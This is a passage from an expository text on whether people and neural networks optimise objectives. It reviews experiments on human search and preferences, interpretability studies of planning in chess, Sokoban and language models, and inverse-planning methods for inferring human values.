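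|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible answers | 41% | 70% | 57% | 84% |
| Answers with no guard to spare, or no stranger left to add | 74% | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Average steps undone per problem | 8.2 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

Students with a target undid more steps and found many more of the best answers than students without one. Carruthers argues that students without a target replaced the stated goal with an easier one that they could check. The second row supports her argument. In about a quarter of their answers, students looking for the fewest guards kept at least one guard they could have removed immediately.

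A target also suggests that a better answer exists, so someone weighing effort against results would have a good reason to work longer after hearing it. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that people pursue the objective they are given, but not against resource-rational models.

Students also did better on the version about strangers than on the version about guards, although the underlying problem was the same. The concept account predicts such a difference, and the optimisation account predicts little or none. Unfortunately, the displays also differed, because in the strangers version choosing a person coloured everyone that person knew, so students could see at a glance who was still available.

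### Stopping at good enough

Giving people a target turns optimising into something like satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough, except that the experimenter sets the standard. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people usually set their own standard because they can't examine every option.

In an experiment reported in *Adaptivity and optimization under constraints* (Koenen and Varma, 2023), students had ten blocks in each of three colours and three minutes to build towers worth as many points as possible. A 50-point tower took one block of each colour, a 60-point tower two pink and one green, and a 100-point tower two green and one black. The obvious plan is to build five 100-point towers, which uses up the green blocks and earns 500 points. Someone satisfied with 500 stops planning there. Someone who wants 520 has to swap one of those towers for two 60-point ones,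 and can then stop. Only someone still dissatisfied will find the maximum of 540, for example with three 100-point towers and four 60-point ones.

The 45 students found the maximum in an average of 1.3 of their three attempts. Across this task and two easier versions, they found an average of 1.6 of the three best answers on their first attempts and 2.0 on their third, although nobody told them how they had done. People with a fixed standard would have had no reason to improve once they had met it. But stopping early did not save these students any time, because they had to wait for the timer anyway.

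In 2011 the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published a more direct test of when people stop searching. They showed people lists of sums written out in words, each worth its total in dollars. People could change their selection at any time and were paid for whatever they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option. Most people went through the options one at a time and stopped once they found one above a certain value, as Simon had proposed.

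Stopping at the first option that meets a set standard can itself be the best policy. For example, someone looking for a flat might score each one from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and subtract 2 points for each viewing. If the best flat so far scores x, another viewing improves on it by (100 − x)²/200 points on average. This equals the 2 points subtracted when x is 80, so the best standard is 80. Finding a flat that scores at least 80 takes five viewings on average, and its average score is 90, which leaves 80 points after subtracting 10 for the viewings. A standard of 60 or 90 leaves 75.

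An optimiser should lower the standard to 60 if each viewing now takes 8 points off the final score, whereas someone who just wants "a decent flat" might keep the old standard. Caplin and his colleagues found that people's standards fell when the sums were harder to work out, as optimal search predicts. But standards also rose when the list was longer, which the theory doesn't predict, because the next option takes as much effort to check on a long list as on a short one. People seem to adjust their standards sensibly without calculating them.

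### Preferences that depend on the question

In these experiments, someone else supplied the objective, or at least the points. When people have only their own preferences to guide them, their answers can depend on how they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets such as these.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
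| Safe | 35/36, wins $4 | 1/36, loses $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36, wins $16 | 25/36, loses $1.50 | $3.85 |

When offered a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet, but would sell it for $3.75 and the long shot for $5. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, her choice implies that she prefers $3.75 to $5. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, published in 1971, 127 of 173 people made this reversal every time they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives caused the reversals, but they found the same pattern when people played for real money.

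The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amounts of money, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the chances of winning. No single ranking of the bets can produce both answers. People work out a preference when asked for one, and the question affects which features they use.

### Categories built for a purpose

People can also form concepts on the spot. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied goal-derived categories, such as "things to take from a burning house". Children, photo albums and passports have little in common except that people would want to save them from a fire. Barsalou found that people rated such things as more similar after hearing the category. This fits Goodman's point about similarity, since here the goal determines which properties matter.

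These categories have better and worse members, as ordinary ones do, but for a different reason. A robin is a good example of a bird largely because it resembles other birds. A good example of a food to eat on a diet is one with very few calories, even if most foods people eat on diets have more. Barsalou called such extremes "ideals". Membership therefore works rather like a score, and asking how well something fits the category is close to asking how well it serves the goal.

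This makes it hard to separate the two accounts. A man who grabs the photo album because it is "irreplaceable" is applying a concept, but the concept also functions as an objective. The experiments used ratings and lists, though, so they don't show whether people in a real fire compare their possessions or take the first irreplaceable thing they see.

### Games that people make up

People sometimes invent their own goals, as when Gareth Wild set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) studied such goals by placing people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asking them to invent a one-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a short program that scores a person's play.

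A simple throwing game shows how this works. The program defines two events. In a "direct hit", the player stands on the rug and throws a ball, which comes to rest in the bin. In a "bounce hit", the ball touches the wall on the way. The scoring rule is

score = (direct hits) + 3 × (bounce hits)

Four direct hits and two bounce hits earn 10 points, which beats seven direct hits. But the program can't count anything until it has a definition of a throw, such as the player holding a ball, letting go, and not touching it again until it stops.

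The people who invented goals shared many of these building blocks. The five most common structures, such as "the player holds an object", made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People's knowledge of objects also limited what they proposed. They proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, and a few proposed throwing blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

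Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games, in two stages.

1. It learns to score a game for human likeness, using a weighted sum of 89 features. The weights are those that best separate the 98 real games from damaged copies, in which a random part of the program has been replaced.
2. It changes games at random and sorts the results by type, such as throwing or stacking. A new game stays if it is the first of its type or scores higher than the one already there.

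One hundred people rated games on seven five-point scales without knowing which ones people had invented and which ones a model had generated. When the model's game was of a type that people had also invented, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any scale. The model's games of other types scored 1.4 points lower than human games for human likeness and 1.0 point lower for fun, and their parts often made sense separately but not together.

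The first result is weaker than it sounds, because the raters agreed poorly. The data are compatible with real games scoring about 0.7 points higher for human likeness. The games that the model scored highest also struck people as less creative, so the model seems to have learned what a typical game looks like.

These programs fit both accounts. Each outputs a number that a player can try to maximise, as the optimisation account requires. Each is also built from concepts such as "throw" and "in the bin", without which there would be nothing to score. The programs people write here define success, whereas in program induction people look for a program that explains examples. The study can't show that people's goals naturally come with a score, because the instructions required one. Davidson and colleagues admit that they don't know how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

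### Whether a changing objective is still an objective

A defender of optimisation can accept all of this and still argue that people optimise, because an objective can be temporary or combine several aims. A student who leaves a spare guard in place may be minimising both the number of guards and their own effort. Someone whose preference between two bets reverses may have one objective when choosing and another when pricing.

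If people build an objective during a task, it should at least govern what they do next. Without that requirement the claim can't be tested, because an objective can be made up to fit any behaviour. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported an experiment in which students heard an unpleasant noise and said whether they would listen to it again for a given sum, either 10 or 50 cents. The students then named their own price. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and the others for about 40, but both groups asked for more to listen for longer. The starting point was arbitrary, but the later answers were consistent with one another, as they should be if the students were following an objective they had just built. However, when Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment, the first sum had a much smaller effect,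 so the objective may have been less arbitrary than it looked.

The reply also explains the bets fairly well. If people give more weight to amounts of money when they have to answer in money, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found this in 1990 with prizes such as a restaurant dinner. But the prediction comes from a theory of how people handle the question, and the statement that people have two objectives would not have led to it.

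The order of events is harder to reconcile with the reply. An objective can explain a choice only if it exists before the choice is made. In 2004 Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak asked people how desirable they found various features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, and how much each mattered. People then considered two job offers, each better in some respects. Before they had committed to either offer, they came to favour one, rating its good features more highly than they had at first and the other offer's good features less highly. Learning that one job was in an attractive location was enough to shift their ratings of unrelated features.

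An analyst who measured the ratings at the end would find that people had picked the job that scored best on their own objective, but making the choice had partly shaped that objective. The offers were hypothetical, and people may hold firmer views about a commute they make every day. But for choices like these, a good match between what people say they value and what they pick is weak evidence that the values came first.

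## Analogy and search inside AI models

Psychologists have to infer from people's answers whether an objective came before a choice. In contrast, researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes on the way to an answer, change one, and see whether the answer changes. That makes networks useful for studying how one system can combine stored patterns, relations and search, even though networks aren't people.

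A network's output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce a loss, a score of how bad the outputs are. Training is explicit optimisation, but the network it produces need not optimise anything. Suppose a programmer trains a network to give the best move from every position in the three-disc Tower of Hanoi. Like a human player, it could reach a perfect score with a memorised table, the recursive recipe or a search, and the loss would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the programmer would have to try the network on new problems or look inside it.

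### Letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers first tried testing models on new problems. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" GPT-3 was trained on much of the internet and might have been reproducing answers to similar puzzles, so in 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and two of its successors did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu responded in 2025 that models did better on such puzzles when they could run code for tasks such as counting.

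Those models are now several generations old. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models puzzles based on scrambled alphabets. If the alphabet starts m, q, a, t, z and "m q a" becomes "m q t", the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in that alphabet, so "q a t" becomes "q a z". The puzzles used six kinds of rule, including sorting letters and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Half of the puzzles used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart. Each model was given 100 puzzles for each kind of rule at each spacing.

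| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart | Weakest rule at two places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extending a sequence (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Repairing (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sorting (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Repairing (3%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Repairing (7%) |

People in the 2025 study by Webb and his colleagues scored 51.5% with letters two places apart. Four of the five models scored higher, although nobody tested people and models side by side. The failure that Lewis and Mitchell found was evidently not a permanent limit of language models. However, all the puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, and the models did not have equal computing time. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-5.4 fell to 89.3% on neighbouring letters.

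We can infer little about GPT-5.4's method from its near-perfect score, just as we can infer little about people from an experiment in which everyone does well. When the letters were two places apart, Qwen solved almost none of the repair puzzles but about 75% of the other five kinds. A solver that knows the new alphabet's order well should be able to use it for repairs too, unless it can't find the wrong letter. Long and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy scores can't establish whether that is why Qwen failed.

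### What probes and interventions establish

One of the two main ways researchers look inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the network's move after next, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, that activity contains information about the property, but the network may not be using it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance even though the model has nothing to plan.

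An intervention changes a model's internal activity while keeping the input the same. Researchers can delete part of the activity, add to it, or "patch" it by copying in activity from a different input. If the output changes as predicted, that activity contributes to the output. A probe alone can't show this, because it can read information from activity that doesn't affect the output. Similarly, a speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but pushing the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster.

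Interventions can mislead too. Deleting something may damage the network more generally, in which case worse performance proves little about the role of what was deleted. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) therefore treats any single kind of intervention as weak evidence and applies six. Researchers can also compare an intervention with a random change of the same size. Similarly, they can compare a probe with one trained on a network that has random weights.

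### How models complete an analogy

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, used both methods on prompts like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts (here, who wrote each book) and couldn't give the answer without the first pair, so wrong answers reflected failures of analogy rather than gaps in knowledge. The three models had 7 to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

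The team first stopped the end of the prompt from drawing on particular earlier words. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. They then copied the activity at those words into a second prompt that asked for a description of it. The descriptions contained facts about Austen and the novel whether or not the model answered correctly, but they contained the relation "author of" much less often when the model got the analogy wrong.

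The team used two interventions to test whether analogies failed only because a relation was missing. They replaced the first pair in failed analogies with a pair from a successful analogy with the same relation. For the remaining failures, they patched the activity at the second name (such as "Jane Austen") into the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

The table divides each model's failures by what it took to fix them.

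| Model | Fixed by a better first pair | Fixed only by patching | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 23.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 19.7% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 17.5% | 50.2% |

So these models sometimes encoded the relation but failed to apply it. The patching figures are probably slightly too high, because the team tried every combination of layers and reported the best one. Still, the pattern differs from Gick and Holyoak's finding that most people could apply a story once they had a hint that it might help. The models can fail even though the words "is to" and "as" provide that hint every time.

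Lee and colleagues also gave models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The wrong option shared many of the first story's nouns. A probe of the middle layers could tell analogous pairs from merely similar-sounding ones with 82.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When a model chose correctly, more words in the two analogous stories were each other's closest match, such as "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When it chose wrongly, the closer matches were mostly with the similar-sounding story. This looks like the one-to-one matching in Gentner's theory, but the team only measured the matches and did not change them to see whether the answer changed.

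### A gap between probes and answers

A probe can also do much better than the model's own answers. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) studied parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". The task was to rank candidate phrases by how well they paralleled a given one. On a scale where 1 means every true parallel came first, a probe on a small Llama model scored 0.93, while the model itself scored 0.18 when asked for the ranking in words.

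Although this gap suggests that the model contains knowledge of rhetoric that it fails to use, the probe may have been detecting which phrases were close together rather than which were parallel. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and a method that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. The probe read activity from the whole sermon, which can carry information about position, whereas the prompt listed the candidates in random order.

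A second task was to rank stories by whether they illustrated the same proverb. The probe and the small model's answers both scored about 0.35, so the probe found no knowledge beyond what the answers showed. Two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.82 on the stories and 0.90 or more on the sermons from their answers alone.

### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence for search inside a network comes from games, where researchers know what a good plan looks like. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network proposes moves and a separate search explores them. Training teaches the network to propose the moves that the search ends up favouring. When the network plays alone, choosing each move in one pass through its layers, it looks like purely amortised optimisation, with the results of past searches stored as quick responses.

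Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that a chess network considers later moves when choosing its next one. They collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook goes to h4 for checkmate. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, information about the rook's later move to h4 should affect that choice.

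Leela keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the team could patch one square at a time, replacing its activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in this puzzle) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle was equivalent to cutting it only to about 37%. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

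The team chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. They also didn't test whether the network compares one line of play with another, which explicit optimisation would require. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

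But Leela doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first after some layer but not at the end, even though the look-ahead was working normally. Most of the winning moves sacrificed material, and in about two thirds of cases Leela played a quiet move instead.

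Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they shifted its activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. The changed network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than uncover answers the network had already found.

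The training objective didn't cause these failures. When the team ran the search used in training on the lost puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. Leela probably never saw them in training, and it applied a pattern that worked well in ordinary games. Leela also has an output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of the lost puzzles it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela played. A player that chose the move with the best estimated outcome would have got these right. Leela therefore contains look-ahead and something like an objective, but its moves don't consistently follow either.

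The strong players Bilalić and his colleagues tested also missed a better move, but at an earlier stage, because a familiar pattern kept them from finding it at all.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

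Probes could predict from the network's activity, square by square, where the player would go next and which way each box would move. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the network wait a few steps before acting, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

To test whether the network followed these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The team then added activity that the probes associated with "never go here" along the short route, and activity for the correct direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. It made the network send a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for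 random changes. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method in a network of the same design:

1. The network marks a first step beside each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
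3. At an obstacle the marks become negative. The negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form.
4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The marks sit in 59 "path channels", each of which is a map of the board for one or more directions of movement. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The team also used their account to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

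Few networks show such clear evidence of search. The search is also explicit optimisation if a path's strength tracks how much reward it will bring, because the network is then comparing options by an objective. If the strength mostly reflects whether the path can be completed, the network is searching for a route that works, like the General Problem Solver.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose a rhyme before reaching the end of the line, even though language models produce text one piece at a time. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing "rabbit" influenced the line before the model wrote that word. When the team altered that activity, both the rhyme and the words leading up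 to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later, and also to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. They tested the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The largest version they examined in detail, with 14 billion weights, got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the activity for the planned word made the right article less likely in the "an" sentences, and boosting it corrected many failures.

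The results were weaker for couplets. When the team injected a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with it about 40% of the time, compared with a rhyming rate of about 60% without interference. The middle of the second line also changed, but a model given the altered line without its last word was no more likely to reach the new rhyme than when given the original line. These models therefore met the first condition for planning but mostly not the second.

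Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how much the results of a probe and an intervention can differ. They studied couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then patched in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

| Model | Probe finds the rhyme at the line break | Patching the line break changes the rhyme |
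|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 63% of the time |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |

Qwen and Llama drew on the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. Information about the rhyme was also present at the line break, but the two models did not use it. In Gemma, five of the components that carry information between words accounted for about 90% of the effect. The exact size of the 63% figure is uncertain because it is an average over only five pairs of couplets, with results ranging from 40% to 90%.

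The positive result for Gemma shows only that the model carries a rhyme sound forward and uses it. It does not show that the model picks a word and builds a line towards it, as Haiku did. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that information that can be read from a model about later events in a story may be anticipation and not a plan. None of these experiments shows a model weighing several possible rhymes and keeping the best.

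### What networks can show about people

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) argue that a program can match people's answers without explaining how people reach them, just as an aeroplane flies without showing how a bird does. They want a model of human analogy to share people's errors and response times and to follow the steps that a psychological theory proposes. They also hold that the mechanisms inside language models are completely different from people's. That claim goes further than the evidence, given the matching that Lee and colleagues found between analogous stories, though a partial likeness doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

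A network can be a counterexample to the claim that an ability requires a particular mechanism or origin. Anderson thought that means-ends analysis was innate in people. The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone to work back from goals, so a system can learn this kind of search. But its training took 250 million moves, far more than anyone makes in learning a puzzle, so people may well start with something the network lacked.

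Kuperwajs and colleagues trained a network to predict people's moves in four-in-a-row. It builds no tree of moves and replies, but it may still look ahead, since Leela's network does so in a single pass without building a tree. Until someone examines the four-in-a-row network in the same way, its success isn't evidence for or against search in people.

Shared errors would be better evidence of a shared method than shared successes. One possible shared error is being misled by surface similarity. This happens to people when they search their memories for an analogy, and the models that failed Lee and colleagues' story test had matched the stories with similar nouns. But people fail to recall a useful story, whereas the models were shown the right story and chose the other one, so the errors occur at different stages.

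## Modelling human values and predicting advanced AI

An AI system that has to work out what someone wants can usually observe only what the person does. Many such systems use inverse planning, which means assuming a model of how people plan and finding the goals that would have led to the observed behaviour. If the model is wrong about how people plan, the system may serve goals they don't have.

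### Working backwards from choices

A model that expected perfect choices would fail at a person's first mistake, so researchers usually assume that people tend to choose well. The most common version is the noisily rational choice rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, Q(a) is the total reward they can expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. Suppose a man values coffee at 2 points and tea at 1. At β = 0 he picks at random. At β = 1 he picks coffee 73% of the time, and at β = 5 he picks it 99% of the time.

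The observer runs the rule backwards with Bayes' law. If R is a possible reward function, then

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

so a reward function becomes more probable if it would have made the person's actions likely. Developers use the same rule when they train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their complaint is that the rule treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, although many human errors are systematic.

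### Mistaking inattention for a preference

Suppose drivers can take either of two roads to a town. They gain 100 points for arriving and lose 100 for crashing. They also lose 4 points for time and fuel on the direct road, or 6 on the other road, whether or not they arrive. The direct road has a patch of ice between parked cars, and anyone who drives over it has a 40% chance of sliding into one. For a driver who has seen the ice, the direct road is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 − 4 = 16 points.

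| Driver | Value of direct road | Value of other road | Chance of taking direct road (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the ice | 16 | 94 | Almost zero |
| Overlooks the ice | 96 | 94 | 88% |
| Sees the ice and enjoys it by 80 points | 96 | 94 | 88% |

An observer sees 88 out of 100 drivers take the direct road and assumes that they all saw the ice. Noise can't explain this, because even at β = 0 the rule predicts that only half of them would take it. To fit the drivers' choices, the observer has to add a reward of 80 points for driving on ice, nearly as much as the reward for arriving. An assistant that used this reward would accept a detour costing 10 points to take drivers across a frozen car park.

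The explanations that drivers enjoyed the ice and that they overlooked it predict different behaviour in some situations, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's rival splits between planner and reward, which predict the same behaviour in every situation. If the ice were somewhere harmless, only people who enjoyed it would go looking for it. An observer with more data can therefore tell the two explanations apart, but only if they consider that drivers may have overlooked the ice.

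In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) present a program that infers a person's reward together with their construal, the simplified version of the task they have in mind. It uses value-guided construal as its model of how people simplify a task. The researchers also prove an upper limit on how badly an observer can do by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times as high, so the danger is greatest with people who plan far ahead.

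They tested the program on simulated walkers in three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some contained pale squares that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but hadn't noticed the pale squares, so he reached pink in one maze and went to yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards confidently inferred that he preferred yellow. The program that also inferred construals correctly identified his preference for pink, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants were right.

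People can evidently make this kind of inference, but the instructions helped them a lot by stating that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers miss the pale squares. Outside the laboratory, an observer must first think of what the person might be unaware of. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't claim a government benefit because they have never heard of it, but who would seem uninterested to a careless observer.

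### Estimating what a driver ignores

The 100-point stakes and the 40% chance of sliding come from DrivingWorld, a small simulated world that Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues built for *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (October 2025). They take the rewards as known and infer what the driver tends to ignore. In their model, a driver chooses a construal according to its value for planning plus a bias towards or against noticing each kind of object. For instance, someone from southern California might have a bias against noticing ice. The program looks for the biases that make the observed driving most probable.

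The team simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recorded 125 trips by each. The program recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that the simulated drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, which left little trace of the bias in their driving.

They also tested whether ordinary inverse planning could explain the same behaviour by inventing a reward. They simulated 100 trips by a driver biased against noticing ice, then fitted the ordinary model to those trips by adjusting the amount of noise, the discounting of later rewards and a bonus for driving on ice between cones. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes never arrived. Inferring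 a false preference can therefore lead to wrong predictions about behaviour as well as a mistaken view of someone's values, and an observer can use those wrong predictions to detect the mistake.

Finally, the team tested the program on ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The program used 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers to recover their biases about how other vehicles were moving. The other vehicles followed paths that real people had driven, but the simulated drivers followed the model that the program assumed, so the results show that the method works if people's attention works as the model describes. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that a driver picks one construal at the start and keeps it, whereas people seem to add obstacles as they encounter them, as in Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model.

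### Values as learned concepts

All of these methods assume that a recoverable reward function underlies the behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this leaves out most of what people mean by values. A preference only ranks one option above another, while concepts such as "helpful", "honest" or "healthy" also describe what is good about an option. Without that description, an observer can't tell how the person would judge something new.

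One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom.

1. Evaluate: she judges each country separately by political freedom and by material security.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can. The result may be a ranking, or she may find that neither country is better.
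3. Decide: she acts on whatever ranking she has.

Someone choosing between a rich country and another may find neither better without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 in the rich country would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. No single utility function can represent this gap in her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps.

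A defender of reward functions can reply that the concepts are just features, and that the reward is a weighted sum such as 3 × helpfulness + 2 × honesty. That handles many cases, but it assumes a fixed trade-off between the concepts. It also takes the value of each feature as given, when working out those values is most of the task. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires inferring what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier.

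*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Economists try to isolate the values by setting aside choices made under addiction, or by "laundering" preferences to remove biases. But to decide what to remove, they need an idea of what is good for the person, which the preferences alone can't supply.

Kaj Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a more direct approach in *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015). Nobody can define well-being or rights precisely enough to program them. But if the human brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules, an AI system that used similar rules might form similar concepts. Sotala also listed reasons it might not, including the roles of the body and social life in human thought.

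*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that human values are concepts. If an animal can reach a place with food in a single step from any of four other places, it would be useful for the animal to group those four under one concept and to like being in any of them. On this view, people come to value friendship or honesty for its own sake because the concept covers many situations that turned out well in the past. The proposal combines the two accounts, since the feeling attached to a concept stores the results of past rewards, much as amortised optimisation does.

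In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge gives culture a larger role. He thinks people learn concepts such as fairness mainly from the language around them, and that the brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts. This would explain why repeating two political ideas together can make supporters of one come to like the other, even when neither implies the other. Millidge calls much of this speculative. He may underrate drives such as the wish for status, which seem to stay strong after people have enough to eat. People can also value things they struggle to put into words, so the concepts needn't be linguistic.

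None of this work has yet shown that a system that learns concepts predicts people's considered judgements better than one that learns rewards. The best argument for learning concepts concerns new situations, where a record of past choices gives little guidance.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Sotala illustrates this with a change in American law. Landowners traditionally controlled everything above their land, to any height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Anyone relying on a list of landowners' past preferences would have favoured the old rule. Knowing *why* people wanted to control their land makes it possible to see that a plane at 10,000 metres interferes with very little of what they wanted that control for.

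But the same example also shows a difficulty with relying on concepts. Before aeroplanes, "the owner controls all the air above" and "the owner controls as much air as they can use" gave the same answer in almost every dispute, so data from that period could not show which one people meant. The small grid puzzle was also ambiguous after one example, but it had a hidden rule, which a second example revealed. With land ownership, there may have been no answer until people had to choose one.

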